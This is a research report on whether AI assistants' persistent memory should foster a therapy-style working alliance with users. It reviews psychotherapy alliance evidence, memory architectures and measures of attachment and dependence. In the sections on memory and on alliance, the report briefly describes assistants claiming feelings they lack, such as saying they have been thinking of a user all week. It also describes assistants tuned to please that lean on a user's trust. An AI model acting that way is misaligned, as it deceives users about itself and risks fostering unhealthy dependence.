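# Should an AI Assistant's Memory Build or Limit Alliance with Its Users?

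## What working alliance, persistent memory and dependence mean

Working alliance is a term from psychotherapy research for the collaboration between a helper and the person helped. Patients who report a good alliance with their therapist tend to do better. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled some 300 studies in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* and found a correlation of about .28 between alliance and outcome. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now have persistent memory, so they keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. Some people take the therapy finding as a reason to let assistants get to know their users and build a similar alliance. Critics expect the same memory to cause attachment and dependence. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because words like "relationship" and "reliance" cover several different things.

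Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have a job interview in ten days and dread it. They agree on a goal (getting through the interview without freezing) and a method (rehearsing one hard question aloud each day, then going over the answer). A week later, the user opens a new conversation. An assistant without memory would have no record of this plan. An assistant with a note about the interview could recall the goal and ask whether it still stands, resume the practice where they left off, or say that it has been thinking of the user all week. The same note would support any of these responses, though they are very different ways to treat a person.

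### Alliance: goals, tasks and bond

The psychologist Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, adapted the psychoanalytic idea of a working alliance to fit any therapy. He described the alliance as having three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

Goal agreement means that both parties accept what they are aiming for. This can be hard to reach. Patients in psychoanalytic treatment are expected to accept that their own ways of thinking and acting cause much of their trouble, and Bordin pointed out that someone who is going hungry has more urgent things to fix. Task agreement concerns what each party will do. A patient might say whatever comes to mind on the couch, or record each time they stood up for themselves. Bordin was convinced that a task helps only to the extent that the therapist can link it vividly to what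 the patient feels is wrong. Horvath and Marx add that both sides must see the tasks as relevant and accept responsibility for doing them. The bond consists of trust, liking and feeling cared for.

Bordin thought that a working alliance could also exist outside therapy, such as between a student and a teacher or a community group and its leader. It is therefore reasonable to ask about an alliance between a user and an assistant that helps with interview practice. In a footnote, he extended the idea to prisons, where staff and inmates tend to settle on getting through their time together with as little upset as possible. That is an alliance of a sort, but it changes nobody, so a chatbot's high alliance score may not mean that its users are changing.

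Bordin also held that bonds differ in kind as well as in strength. A therapist who gives a patient a form for daily record-keeping develops a different kind of bond from one who shares personal feelings. Two people will care more about liking each other if they plan to meet three times a week for years than if they expect to part within three months. By that reasoning, the interview user needs to trust the assistant's feedback for ten days and perhaps needs little else from the bond. But persistent memory turns a string of short errands into an open-ended relationship, where he expected liking to start to matter.

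The standard measure of working alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI). According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital, the full version has 36 statements, 12 each on goals, tasks and bond, and the respondent rates each statement from 1 to 7. A short form has 12 statements. In the clinician's version, which an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico distributes as CASAA's *Working Alliance Inventory*, the clinician rates, for example, whether therapist and client are working toward agreed goals (goal), whether they agree on what the client needs to do to improve matters (task), and whether they trust each other (bond). Of the 105 newer articles that Flückiger and colleagues located, 73 used a questionnaire built on WAI items.

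The three parts of working alliance are easier to separate in theory than in people's answers. When Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, gave the short form to 742 Dutch outpatients, the goal and task scores correlated at .87, which suggests that patients barely distinguished them. The bond score correlated somewhat less strongly with goals (.71) and tasks (.65). A single total score for an assistant therefore doesn't show whether users rated it for a useful plan or a friendly manner, and telling these apart requires looking at the bond score separately.

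The questionnaire is also hard to apply to software. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies of AI-based and other digital therapy tools and knew of no standard definition of alliance between a chatbot and its user. Several of the studies simply applied the WAI to these tools. In some, the chatbot set the goals at the start of the conversation, and it is not clear that a user who goes along with such goals has agreed to them. The bond items fit even less well, because mutual respect requires both parties to be capable of respect. Even between humans, these items do not always apply outside therapy. *The “good enough” facilitator* used the short WAI in a non-therapy setting and dropped one bond item as irrelevant there. It is sensible to use "digital working alliance" only for what a user reports about an app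 or chatbot, and to leave open whether anything in the software corresponds to that report.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It is a large, fixed set of numbers that turns an input text into an output text. Persistent memory is a separate store of text, plus software that puts pieces of that text back into the input. *Data Agents* (2026) describes long-term memory this way, with the system retrieving parts of an external store, such as a database, as needed.

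A memory system first stores information, as separate facts, a running summary of the user, or a searchable archive of old conversations. Many products combine these. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a fairly typical design. A program breaks each chat log into short factual statements about the user, adds the new ones to the store and updates old ones that have changed. After every fifty new facts, a language model merges those that are similar and close in time.

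The note's contents depend on the instructions for writing it. One set, reproduced in *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), tells the system to record career aspirations, future plans, specific dates, and emotional states and reactions, drawing only on the user's messages and not the assistant's. Under those instructions, the interview note would include the date and the user's dread. But if the assistant had proposed the daily rehearsal and the user had merely answered "sure", the note might well omit the rehearsal. The assistant would then be better equipped to sympathize than to continue the work, an accidental but nontrivial effect of the instructions.

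Commercial products have moved from explicit notes toward automatic ones. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved items that mostly relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. The 2026 version also revises its notes as time passes, so a trip "in July" is later recorded as having happened. A note about the interview would be updated the same way. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation and can search old chats as a separate step, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*; an older version rewrote one summary every 24 hours. By default Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, so presumably it could save the interview but would leave out an anxiety disorder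 behind the dread, unless the user chose otherwise.

The system then selects which stored facts to give the model. Models can have trouble finding the relevant piece of a very long input, so *ContextFact* (2026) argues for a compact set of relevant evidence instead of the whole history. A common method converts the new message and each stored fact into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the facts whose numbers are closest to the message's. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past context only when that is likely to improve a response, and Google describes a similar check for its assistant, Gemini. Under the prompt in *M2A* (2026), the model itself decides on each message whether to look something up, writes its reply, and then decides whether the exchange contains anything worth saving.

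Finally, the system places the selected text in the model's input beside the user's new message, and the model composes a reply from both. Nobody has retrained anything. The model that mentions the interview is the same model that serves every other user, with one more line in front of it. (Companies may also train future models on users' chats. OpenAI has a separate setting for that on personal accounts, and it is not how the assistant comes to know about next Thursday.)

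Whether the model uses the note to recall the goal, resume the practice or profess concern therefore depends on how the developer trained and instructed it. An experiment that switches memory on always tests memory together with some way of using it. A model can also express warmth without memory, presenting itself as a friend in the first five minutes by claiming feelings and appearing invested in the user. Researchers call this relationship-seeking, and a remembered detail mainly makes it more convincing. In the interview case, the claim to have been thinking of the user would also be false, because at most a background process rewrote a line of text.

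Personalization is broader than persistent memory and includes any adjustment of replies to information the assistant has or infers about a user. An assistant that shortens its answer because a message seems curt and nervous has personalized its reply without using persistent memory.

### Alliance, attachment, reliance and dependence

Attachment is an emotional tie to the assistant itself, shown for instance by sadness when the conversations end. Confiding in the assistant is not enough. Under the coding rules of *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, even disclosing trauma counts as attachment only if the user also speaks of a relationship or depends emotionally on the replies. So far, we can conclude only that the interview user who confides their dread has engaged in self-disclosure. Attachment is also not bad in itself. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) hold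 in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that affection for or intimacy with an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy.

Users rely on an assistant's advice when they act on its judgment instead of their own, and they can rely on it heavily without feeling anything for the assistant. To detect reliance, researchers can vary the quality of the advice and watch what the user does. For example, a user who follows a bad suggestion to open a job interview with an apology for gaps in the résumé has relied on the assistant too much. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on AI-assisted decisions likewise defines overreliance as accepting output that is wrong.

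People easily mistake this kind of deference for alliance. Flückiger and colleagues print a conversation from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety that shows the difference. The client trusts the therapist as the expert and wants to be told what to do, but thinks the thought diary they had scheduled is rather silly, so they have little agreement on tasks despite the trust. The therapist thanks the client for the trust, says that they need a shared understanding of how to proceed, and tries to find out why the client is reluctant. An assistant tuned to please might have relied on the client's trust and given instructions instead.

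Dependence is the hardest of the four to define. Emotional support has no wrong answers, so dependence can't be measured by whether users accept them, and a threshold based on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. This report similarly defines dependence as continued or growing use or need that no longer serves the user, or that displaces people, skills or judgment the user values. Heavy use doesn't show dependence, since rehearsing every day for ten days before an interview is probably helpful. The signs appear later, and some are visible only outside the chat: the user keeps rehearsing after the job is settled, has stopped asking the friend who used to help, or can't answer a hard question without the assistant.

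Existing questionnaires blur some of these distinctions. An item from the AI Dependence Scale, which *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examines, asks whether people feel uneasy, anxious or upset when they cannot use chatbots. A dependent user would say yes, but so would anyone whose work tool failed the night before a deadline. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) classifies sadness and anxiety about losing the emotional connection with an AI as emotional dependence. Under the definitions above, these feelings are evidence of attachment but are not enough to show dependence.

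The best evidence on whether alliance and dependence are distinct comes from human therapy, where Geurtzen and colleagues built an 18-item questionnaire to measure dependence on a therapist or treatment. The items cover needing the therapist's advice to make decisions, dreading the end of the contact, and believing that nothing else could help. The researchers also wrote items about closeness, such as feeling really understood by the therapist, but removed them because the answers seemed to reflect an ordinary, healthy bond.

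More dependent patients reported stronger alliances, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Dependence correlated at .33 with task agreement, .31 with goal agreement and .28 with the bond. These correlations are modest (the two measures share about a tenth of their variance), so a strong alliance is clearly not the same thing as dependence. But the link is no weaker for goals and tasks than for the bond, which is a reason to doubt that dependence comes only through the friendly part of the alliance. Severity of illness does not seem to explain the link, since patients with worse symptoms reported more dependence but poorer alliances. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether alliance fosters dependence, dependence leads patients to rate the alliance more highly, or something else raises both. Whatever the cause, a high WAI score for an assistant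 is no evidence that its users are free of dependence.

### Two questions in one

Whether an assistant's memory should build or limit alliance with its users depends on two questions. The first is whether alliance is worth building. That depends on whether agreement on goals, agreement on tasks or the bond causes people to do better or only accompanies improvement, and on whether what is true for therapists is also true for software. The second is whether memory builds alliance and, if so, which part of it, and how much attachment or dependence develops as well.

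Whether alliance is valuable and whether memory strengthens it could easily have different answers. Alliance might be valuable even if memory adds little to it, because a user can restate a goal in one sentence. Or memory might greatly strengthen a bond that does nothing for the interview.

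## Whether alliance drives results in psychotherapy

Alliance could correlate with outcome even if it has no effect on it. People who are already recovering may think more highly of their therapist. People who get along easily with others may like their therapist and also recover quickly, with or without that therapist. A correlation alone can't rule out these explanations. Session-by-session records can rule out some of them, and experiments can rule out more.

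### The size of the correlation

Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome across 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from .256 to .299, and only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. A separate analysis of 23 samples of patients who had therapy over the internet, by email, by video or by phone found almost the same correlation, .275, so therapist and patient evidently don't need to meet in person for it to appear.

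Squaring the correlation of .278 gives .077, which means alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in patients' outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve and patients are split into two equal groups by the strength of their alliance, about 59% of those with stronger alliances will have better-than-typical outcomes, compared with 41% of the others. That difference is worthwhile if alliance causes it, but it is too small for an alliance score to predict any one patient's outcome well.

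Two years later, *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) gave the figure as 5% instead of 8%. The two are compatible because the 5% refers only to alliance early in treatment. The 2018 analysis found a correlation of .22 for alliance ratings from the first five sessions, which squares to about 5%, and .30 for ratings from the last few sessions, which squares to 9%. These breakdowns come from a stricter statistical model, which lowers all the figures slightly. The early figure is fairer to use because by the last few sessions, patients have a good idea of whether the treatment worked and may rate the therapist accordingly.

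Patients' tendency to give cheerful answers doesn't seem to explain much of the correlation. The same patient often rates both the alliance and the outcome, so someone with that tendency will score well on both, but the correlation was .25 when patients rated the alliance and .22 when outside observers did. The figures for patients and observers rating the outcome were the same. Alliance correlated at .28 with scores on a standard depression questionnaire, but less strongly with some things that patients did, at .18 for dropping out of treatment and .17 for risk behavior. The data on those two outcomes came almost entirely from addiction treatment, where the correlation is low in general (.14), so it is unclear whether the kind of outcome or the kind of patient made the difference.

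The correlation between alliance and results isn't limited to therapies that treat the relationship as central. It ranged from .20 for cognitive behavioral therapy, which relies heavily on exercises, to .28 for interpersonal therapy, and Flückiger and colleagues could not distinguish these differences from chance.

They also tested whether alliance is a by-product of how ill patients were at the start and how quickly they improved. In 66 studies, adjusting for such factors lowered the correlation between alliance and outcome only from .25 to .22. This is useful evidence, but researchers can adjust only for what they thought to measure. A patient's general ability to use help, for example, would be hard to measure and could easily improve both alliance and recovery.

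The 2018 paper calls alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor" but acknowledges that following patients over time does not establish cause in the experimental sense. It attributes the lack of experiments to the fact that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship with their therapist. However, researchers can assign some patients to an unusually good one, and at least one trial has come close to doing so.

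### Whether alliance or improvement comes first

*Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?* (Zilcha-Mano, 2017) reports that early studies gave mixed results on whether alliance or improvement comes first. In some studies, early improvement predicted later improvement and alliance did not. In others, alliance still predicted the outcome after researchers controlled for early improvement. Most of these studies measured alliance only once, usually in the first weeks. A single score combines the patient's general ability to form satisfying relationships, which predates therapy, with whatever has developed between patient and therapist.

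Researchers can separate these by measuring alliance repeatedly and comparing each patient with themselves. A within-patient effect is a link between changes in one patient's alliance and later changes in that same patient's symptoms. An easygoing temperament can't produce such a link, because the patient has the same temperament every week. Zilcha-Mano tabulates eight studies that looked for within-patient effects in individual treatment, and all eight found that a rise in alliance, as rated by at least one of the people involved, predicted a better outcome. (The table isn't exhaustive, and the article cites two other studies in which alliance did not clearly come before improvement.)

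In one of the eight studies, a trial with 149 depressed patients, some received talking therapy and others received an antidepressant or a placebo pill along with regular clinical meetings. The within-patient effect was similar in all of these groups, so alliance seems to matter even when the treatment is a pill. However, the effect appeared only in the patients' ratings, not in the therapists'. In another of the eight, a study of 65 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, agreement on tasks was the part of the alliance whose changes predicted improvement.

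The largest analysis of this kind is the 2020 one, which pooled the original data from 17 studies in nine countries with 5,350 patients. The researchers ran the same model on every data set, using the first seven sessions. They expressed each score as a distance from that patient's own average, in units of that patient's own standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores usually vary). In simplified form, the model was:

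symptoms at next session = constant + β₁ × alliance at this session + β₂ × symptoms at this session + error

The coefficient β₁ was −.065 (confidence interval −.092 to −.038). When a patient's alliance was one standard deviation above its usual level, their symptoms at the next session were .065 standard deviations below their usual level. In a similar model for the opposite direction, the coefficient was −.148 (−.215 to −.081), so patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower at the end of that session.

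The estimated effect of symptoms on alliance is more than twice that of alliance on symptoms, but the two cover such different lengths of time that their sizes can't be compared. Patients typically reported symptoms before a session and alliance after it, so the path from symptoms to alliance covers about 50 minutes, while the path from alliance to symptoms covers about a week, in which plenty of other things can happen. The estimates do support the conclusion that reverse causation is real and that it probably doesn't explain the whole link between alliance and symptoms.

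This still doesn't prove that alliance helps. Something else that changes from week to week, such as good news at home, could make a patient warm to the therapist at one session and feel better by the next. The model also has no term for session number. Patients generally improve over seven sessions while they get to know their therapist, so some of the link may come from these two trends happening at the same time.

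Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral in which better alliance reduces symptoms and fewer symptoms improve the alliance, but their own coefficients imply that the spiral is weak. Multiplying −.065 by −.148 gives about .01, so when alliance in one session is one standard deviation above usual, its effect on symptoms would raise alliance at the next session by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Alliance also did not clearly carry over directly from one session to the next (the coefficient was .044, and the confidence interval just included zero). The effect of an unusually good session seems to fade quickly, and a lasting benefit would require the alliance to stay good.

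The effect was also stronger in patients whose alliances were generally good and weaker in those with more severe symptoms. With the reported interaction of .027, the coefficient would shrink from −.065 to about −.038 for a patient whose symptoms were one standard deviation worse than average. The people who most need help may therefore benefit less from an improvement in alliance.

The evidence that alliance drives results is weaker for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Strappini, Socci and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 articles. The two studies with the most frequent ratings, of 155 and 108 patients, found no effect of alliance on later symptoms. In the smaller study, patients receiving exposure therapy improved first and rated the alliance more highly afterwards.

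These two results don't outweigh the pooled data, because an effect as small as −.065 is easy to miss with 100 or 150 patients. They still deserve some weight, since Strappini and colleagues observe that recent studies with more careful methods have tended to find less effect of alliance, or none. The disorder could also make a difference. The single-disorder data sets in the 2020 analysis covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder the exercises may account for more of the improvement.

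### How alliance might help

Those exercises are unpleasant. A patient who fears contamination might repeatedly touch a door handle without washing their hands afterward, until the fear subsides. In three of the articles that Strappini and colleagues reviewed, how faithfully patients did the exercises accounted for the entire link between alliance and improvement. Two of the three used the same patients, so this is closer to two findings. The alliance helps here because patients who accept the point of an exercise are more likely to do it, and doing it is what helps them improve. For the user with a job interview in ten days, the equivalent would be agreeing that daily rehearsal is worth the embarrassment and then rehearsing.

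If that is how alliance works, agreement on goals and tasks should matter more than the bond. The review provides some support for this. Across three studies, goal and task agreement had a pooled correlation of about −.20 with symptoms after treatment, meaning that patients with better agreement had fewer symptoms. Across four studies, the correlation for the bond was −.14 and not distinguishable from zero. But the two correlations are not very different, and the bond results varied much more from study to study, perhaps partly because one study used a different questionnaire. The case for goals and tasks is better established in this disorder, but the evidence doesn't show that the bond has no effect.

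The pooled correlation between alliance and symptoms was about −.16, which corresponds to 2% to 3% of the variation in symptoms. This association is weaker than in psychotherapy generally.

Many researchers have studied alliance as a mediator, meaning something that a treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In a 2020 review of 37 such studies, alliance mediated the results in 26 (70.3%). This is encouraging but weak evidence that alliance causes improvement, because a trial can randomly assign patients to therapy without randomly assigning them to a good alliance. Some other trait, such as hopefulness, could lead treated patients both to form better alliances and to improve, and a mediation test cannot detect this if nobody measured that trait.

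According to the criteria Strappini and colleagues apply, better evidence would come from studies that randomly assign patients to treatments, have a control group, include at least 40 patients, compare several possible mediators, measure alliance more than once, and deliberately change the alliance. Among the studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder, seven came from randomized trials and four measured alliance repeatedly, but none deliberately changed it.

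### Estimating the causal effect in psychosis

Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, tried to address this problem with statistics. They reanalyzed a British trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis. The trial had randomly assigned patients to routine care alone or to routine care plus either cognitive behavioral therapy or supportive counseling. Eighteen months later, psychiatrists who didn't know which treatment each patient had received rated the patients' symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210, where lower is better. Patients in the two therapy groups scored about 6 points lower than those who received routine care alone, and the two therapies did about equally well.

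Because patients were randomly assigned, it is safe to attribute those 6 points to therapy, but not to alliance, since the patients who formed good alliances may have been headed for a good outcome anyway. The usual solution is an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. A lottery for a training course is a simple example. Winning makes people more likely to take the course but presumably affects their later earnings only through the course, so comparing winners with losers shows the course's effect, even if only the keenest winners attend.

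Alliance was not randomly assigned, so the researchers combined the random assignment to therapy or routine care with facts about patients from before treatment: education, initial severity, how long the psychosis had gone untreated, and which center they attended. Suppose that patients with more schooling form better alliances when offered therapy. They may also recover better in general, but the researchers can measure that difference in the routine-care group. If schooling makes a bigger difference among patients who were offered therapy, the researchers attribute the extra difference to the number of sessions and the quality of the alliance.

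The estimated effect of each additional session depended heavily on the alliance, which patients rated from 0 to 7 at the fourth session. With the best possible alliance, each session lowered symptoms by 2.91 points (confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). With the worst, each session raised them by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45). Goldsmith and colleagues conclude that therapy with a poor alliance is harmful and that therapists should not continue it.

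The model is a straight line between those two points, so each extra point of alliance improves the effect of a session by about 1.5 symptom points, and therapy starts to help at an alliance of about 5.1 out of 7. Over the six weekly sessions and two boosters described in the paper, the worst alliance would raise symptoms by about 62 points, ten times the average benefit of therapy in the trial, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the 62-point figure most likely results from extending the line to the bottom of the scale, where there may have been hardly any patients.

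The direction also depends on assuming that schooling, severity and the other background facts alter the benefit of therapy only through attendance and alliance. That would be false if, for instance, better-educated patients learned more from the same session with the same alliance. The assumption can't be checked directly, and it could plausibly fail for a therapy that involves homework.

The study also lacked alliance scores for 45% of the treated patients. The researchers filled the gaps using the data they did have, a method that works if those data explain why the scores are missing. Patients who disliked their therapist and left before the fourth session would be a serious exception. The researchers report similar results from an analysis that left out the patients with missing scores, but that doesn't rule out the problem. They also could not separate the therapist's contribution from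 the patient's, because the trial had not assigned therapists at random.

The analysis is a serious attempt to estimate the causal effect of alliance on symptoms, and its result favors alliance if its assumptions hold. It was presented as the first demonstration of such an effect, which is too strong a claim for a result that depends on those assumptions. The questionnaire gave only one overall score, so the analysis can't show which part of the alliance was responsible.

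### A trial that varied the practitioner's warmth

A trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different relationships with a practitioner, though not in psychotherapy. *Components of placebo effect* (2008) reports the results for 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two received sham acupuncture, with a device that looks as if it pierces the skin but doesn't. The practitioner kept conversation to a minimum with one of these groups and was warm, attentive and confident with the other.

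After three weeks, 28% of the patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief of their symptoms, compared with 44% of those who had the businesslike practitioner and 62% of those who had the warm one. The warmer manner gave adequate relief to roughly one additional patient in six. The difference was larger in the symptom scores, which the trial measured on a scale from 0 to 500 (Hall, Lembo and colleagues, 2012, *Catechol-O-Methyltransferase val158met Polymorphism Predicts Placebo Effect in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*). Patients started at about 273 on average, and their scores fell by 30 points on the waiting list, 42 with the businesslike practitioner and 82 with the warm one. The sham needles alone added 12 points of improvement, and the practitioner's warm manner added another 40. Results were similar at six weeks.

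Patients were randomly assigned to a practitioner style, so neither their temperament nor their early improvement can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that how a helper treats someone can change how that person feels. Practitioners were warm because the protocol required it, and patients still benefited, which suggests that the benefit does not require a relationship to arise spontaneously.

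But the trial changed more than warmth. According to *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, practitioners in the warm group also told patients that they had a lot of experience with the treatment, and paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence during the procedure. These behaviors signal competence as much as affection. Quilty and Conboy (2012), in *Relationship of treatment beliefs to subject blinding*, found that patients in this group had more positive expectations and beliefs about the treatment on all six measures. They may have improved because they felt cared for, because they expected the treatment to work, or both. Patients also reported all the outcomes themselves, and grateful patients may report more relief than they feel.

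The result is also hard to reconcile with the studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder, where the evidence was better for agreement on goals and tasks. The patients with bowel trouble had no tasks to agree on beyond turning up and lying still, so the relationship could help only by changing how they felt. A patient with compulsions has to do something difficult at home. The bond may be most useful for easing distress, and agreement on tasks when recovery takes effort, although no study here compared them directly. The user preparing for an interview needs both kinds of help, because a warm manner might reduce the dread but the user would still have to work out how to explain the gaps in the résumé.

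### What therapists and patients contribute

Even if alliance helps, it matters whether the therapist or the patient brings it about. Patients contribute a good deal to it. Flückiger and colleagues mention their trust, capacity for attachment and support from other people. If the benefit came mainly from these factors, training therapists to build better alliances would achieve little.

Comparing therapists who each treat several patients can help separate the therapist's contribution from the patient's. If therapists whose patients report stronger alliances on average also get better average results, something about the therapist seems to matter. If patients with stronger alliances recover better than others who see the same therapist, that would point to the patients, or to how well each one suits that therapist. Flückiger and colleagues cite earlier work which found that therapists account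 for a considerable part of the correlation between alliance and outcome. One of the studies in the review of obsessive-compulsive disorder made the same comparison. Therapists whose patients reported more agreement on goals and tasks got better results, but differences among the patients of the same therapist did not predict the outcome. The bond did not predict the outcome either.

This suggests that helpers can get better at building alliance. It isn't conclusive, because therapists who are good at reaching agreement may also be good at other things, such as choosing the right exercise. When everyone in a study of software uses the same chatbot, the study can't compare helpers, and alliance scores differ only because the users and their conversations do.

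### Disagreement and repair

A good alliance can include disagreement. Therapists call a breakdown in the alliance a rupture, which may be an open quarrel or just a patient who has stopped taking part. Flückiger and colleagues, summarizing other work, report that ruptures are common and that treatments tend to go less well when ruptures are left unresolved. As with other research on alliance, it is unclear which causes which, because ruptures may be harder to mend when the patient is already getting worse.

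Alliance also rises and falls during normal treatment. In one study of panic disorder, researchers asked patients about the alliance before and after each session. It repeatedly rose during sessions and fell between them, so a single score depends partly on when researchers ask.

The session printed in the 2018 paper, in which a client found his thought diary silly, shows what repair can look like. The therapist asked whether the silly part was the diary itself or the thoughts and feelings in it, rather than defending the diary or dropping it. The client said it was a bit of both. As they talked, it came out that he was afraid of taking an honest look at a wilder side of himself that he had given up for marriage and a good job, and that he wasn't sure whether he should discuss the diary with his wife. If the therapist had simply agreed that the diary was silly, he would have kept the client's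 goodwill but wouldn't have learned about these real obstacles to keeping it.

The paper therefore advises therapists to deal with ruptures directly and immediately. It adds that agreeing on goals does not mean automatically accepting the patient's, and that strong alliances often result from negotiation.

Some theorists regard repairing the alliance as a treatment in itself. Zilcha-Mano distinguishes between two kinds of patient. One gets along with the therapist from the start, which creates good conditions for other techniques. The other builds or repairs an alliance with difficulty and may learn something new about relationships, for example that you can complain to someone without losing them. The evidence for this is limited. In a trial with 241 patients, increases in alliance as rated by therapists predicted good sessions more strongly in alliance-focused therapy than in cognitive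 behavioral therapy. That fits the theory but doesn't show that the repairs caused the improvement.

Alliance questionnaires can also miss ruptures. Flückiger and colleagues point out that patients who see themselves as too friendly may report strong alliances out of politeness and keep quiet about what went wrong. A high, steady score could come from a pair who work well together or from a patient who never objects. A helper who always gives way could earn the same score but would never have found out what was wrong with the diary.

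### Dependence on therapists

Researchers have studied the benefits of therapy much more than the possibility that it makes people dependent. Geurtzen and colleagues cite a study in which 18% of current and former patients said they felt, or had felt, highly dependent on their therapist. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, a few clinicians described patients who became less independent as a result of treatment, and named long treatments as a particular risk.

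Professionals disagree about whether patients' dependence is bad. Some regard it as a side effect that prolongs treatment. Others think that people in distress need to rely on someone for a while, and that therapy can't work unless they do. Geurtzen and colleagues quote two psychiatric researchers, Berk and Parker, who hold that some dependence is necessary for therapy to work, but that it can undermine patients' ability to manage by themselves and may grow as therapy continues.

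In the survey of Dutch outpatients that linked dependence to better alliances, the researchers asked patients directly whether they were dependent on their treatment and compared the answers with several sets of more specific questions. The answers were most closely linked to seeing no alternative to the treatment (.60), followed by wanting to stay in contact with the therapist (.44) and relying on the therapist for decisions (.40). The link to feeling close to the therapist was much weaker (.24). So patients can feel close to a therapist without feeling very dependent, and those who do feel dependent mostly believe they have no alternative to the treatment.

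Geurtzen and colleagues suggest how treatment might produce that belief. People in a romantic relationship tend to see other possible partners as less attractive, and patients with a professional helper may similarly start to value the support of friends and family less. Their one-time survey can't test this, and patients who had less support to begin with might need their therapists more.

It is also unclear whether dependence makes treatment less effective. In the Dutch survey, more dependent patients had regained less hope and confidence, but they may have been dependent because they were still struggling. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, a study of hospital patients with chronic depression, found that those who reported depending on their therapist had worse outcomes. The researchers point out that 61% of the patients had a personality disorder, which could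 explain both the dependence and the outcomes. These studies are reason to watch for dependence, but not to assume that it is always harmful.

Most of the evidence in favor of alliance comes from short treatments, while dependence is best documented in people who have been in treatment for a long time, and this difference may matter a great deal. The trials in Zilcha-Mano's table mostly lasted between 10 and 16 weekly sessions, with one of 30, and patients in the two studies of ordinary clinics attended about five and eight sessions on average. In the survey of dependence, half of the patients had already had more than 50 sessions, a quarter had had more than 173, and four out of five had been through at least one earlier treatment.

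For this reason, a planned ending seems a sensible safeguard, although none of these studies compared patients with and without one. It limits how long dependence can build up and gives both sides a reason to have the patient practice managing without the therapist. It also makes dependence easier to notice, because a patient with six sessions left can tell whether they dread the end while there is still time to address it. An assistant with persistent memory has no last session, so its users may never have a reason to ask themselves whether they would dread losing it.

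## Whether alliance with a chatbot predicts benefit

Users of therapy chatbots readily report an alliance, often within days. Far more researchers have measured this alliance than have checked whether users who report a stronger one benefit more. Those who have checked mostly find a weak association, and agreement on goals and tasks usually predicts benefit better than the user's bond with the chatbot does.

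### How highly users rate therapy chatbots

Most studies use the WAI-SR, a revised short form of the WAI scored from 1 to 5, and replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. In human therapy, an average of 3.45 or more conventionally counts as a high alliance, and *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) applies the same threshold to a chatbot.

Woebot, which leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, came close to that mark. According to MobiHealthNews' *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*, 36,070 users rated their alliance with it 3.36 on average, three to five days after signing up. Wysa, a similar chatbot that lets users type more freely, scored slightly higher. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), some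 of whom worked for the company that makes Wysa, found an average of 3.64 among 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression within five days of installing the app. In *Anna vs. Judith*, users of two AI therapies for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one cognitive behavioral, reported a high alliance from the first week.

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, writes its replies with generative AI. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who received Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. They rated their alliance with it at about 3.6, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Dartmouth's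 *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes this as in line with what patients report for in-person providers. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) points out that clinicians reviewed all the messages for safety.

An average alliance score can't show whether alliance predicts benefit with a chatbot as it does with a human therapist. If every Woebot user had given exactly 3.36, the average would be the same, but the scores couldn't predict who benefited. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, wrongly describes Woebot's averages as mirroring the relationship between alliance and outcome in human therapy.

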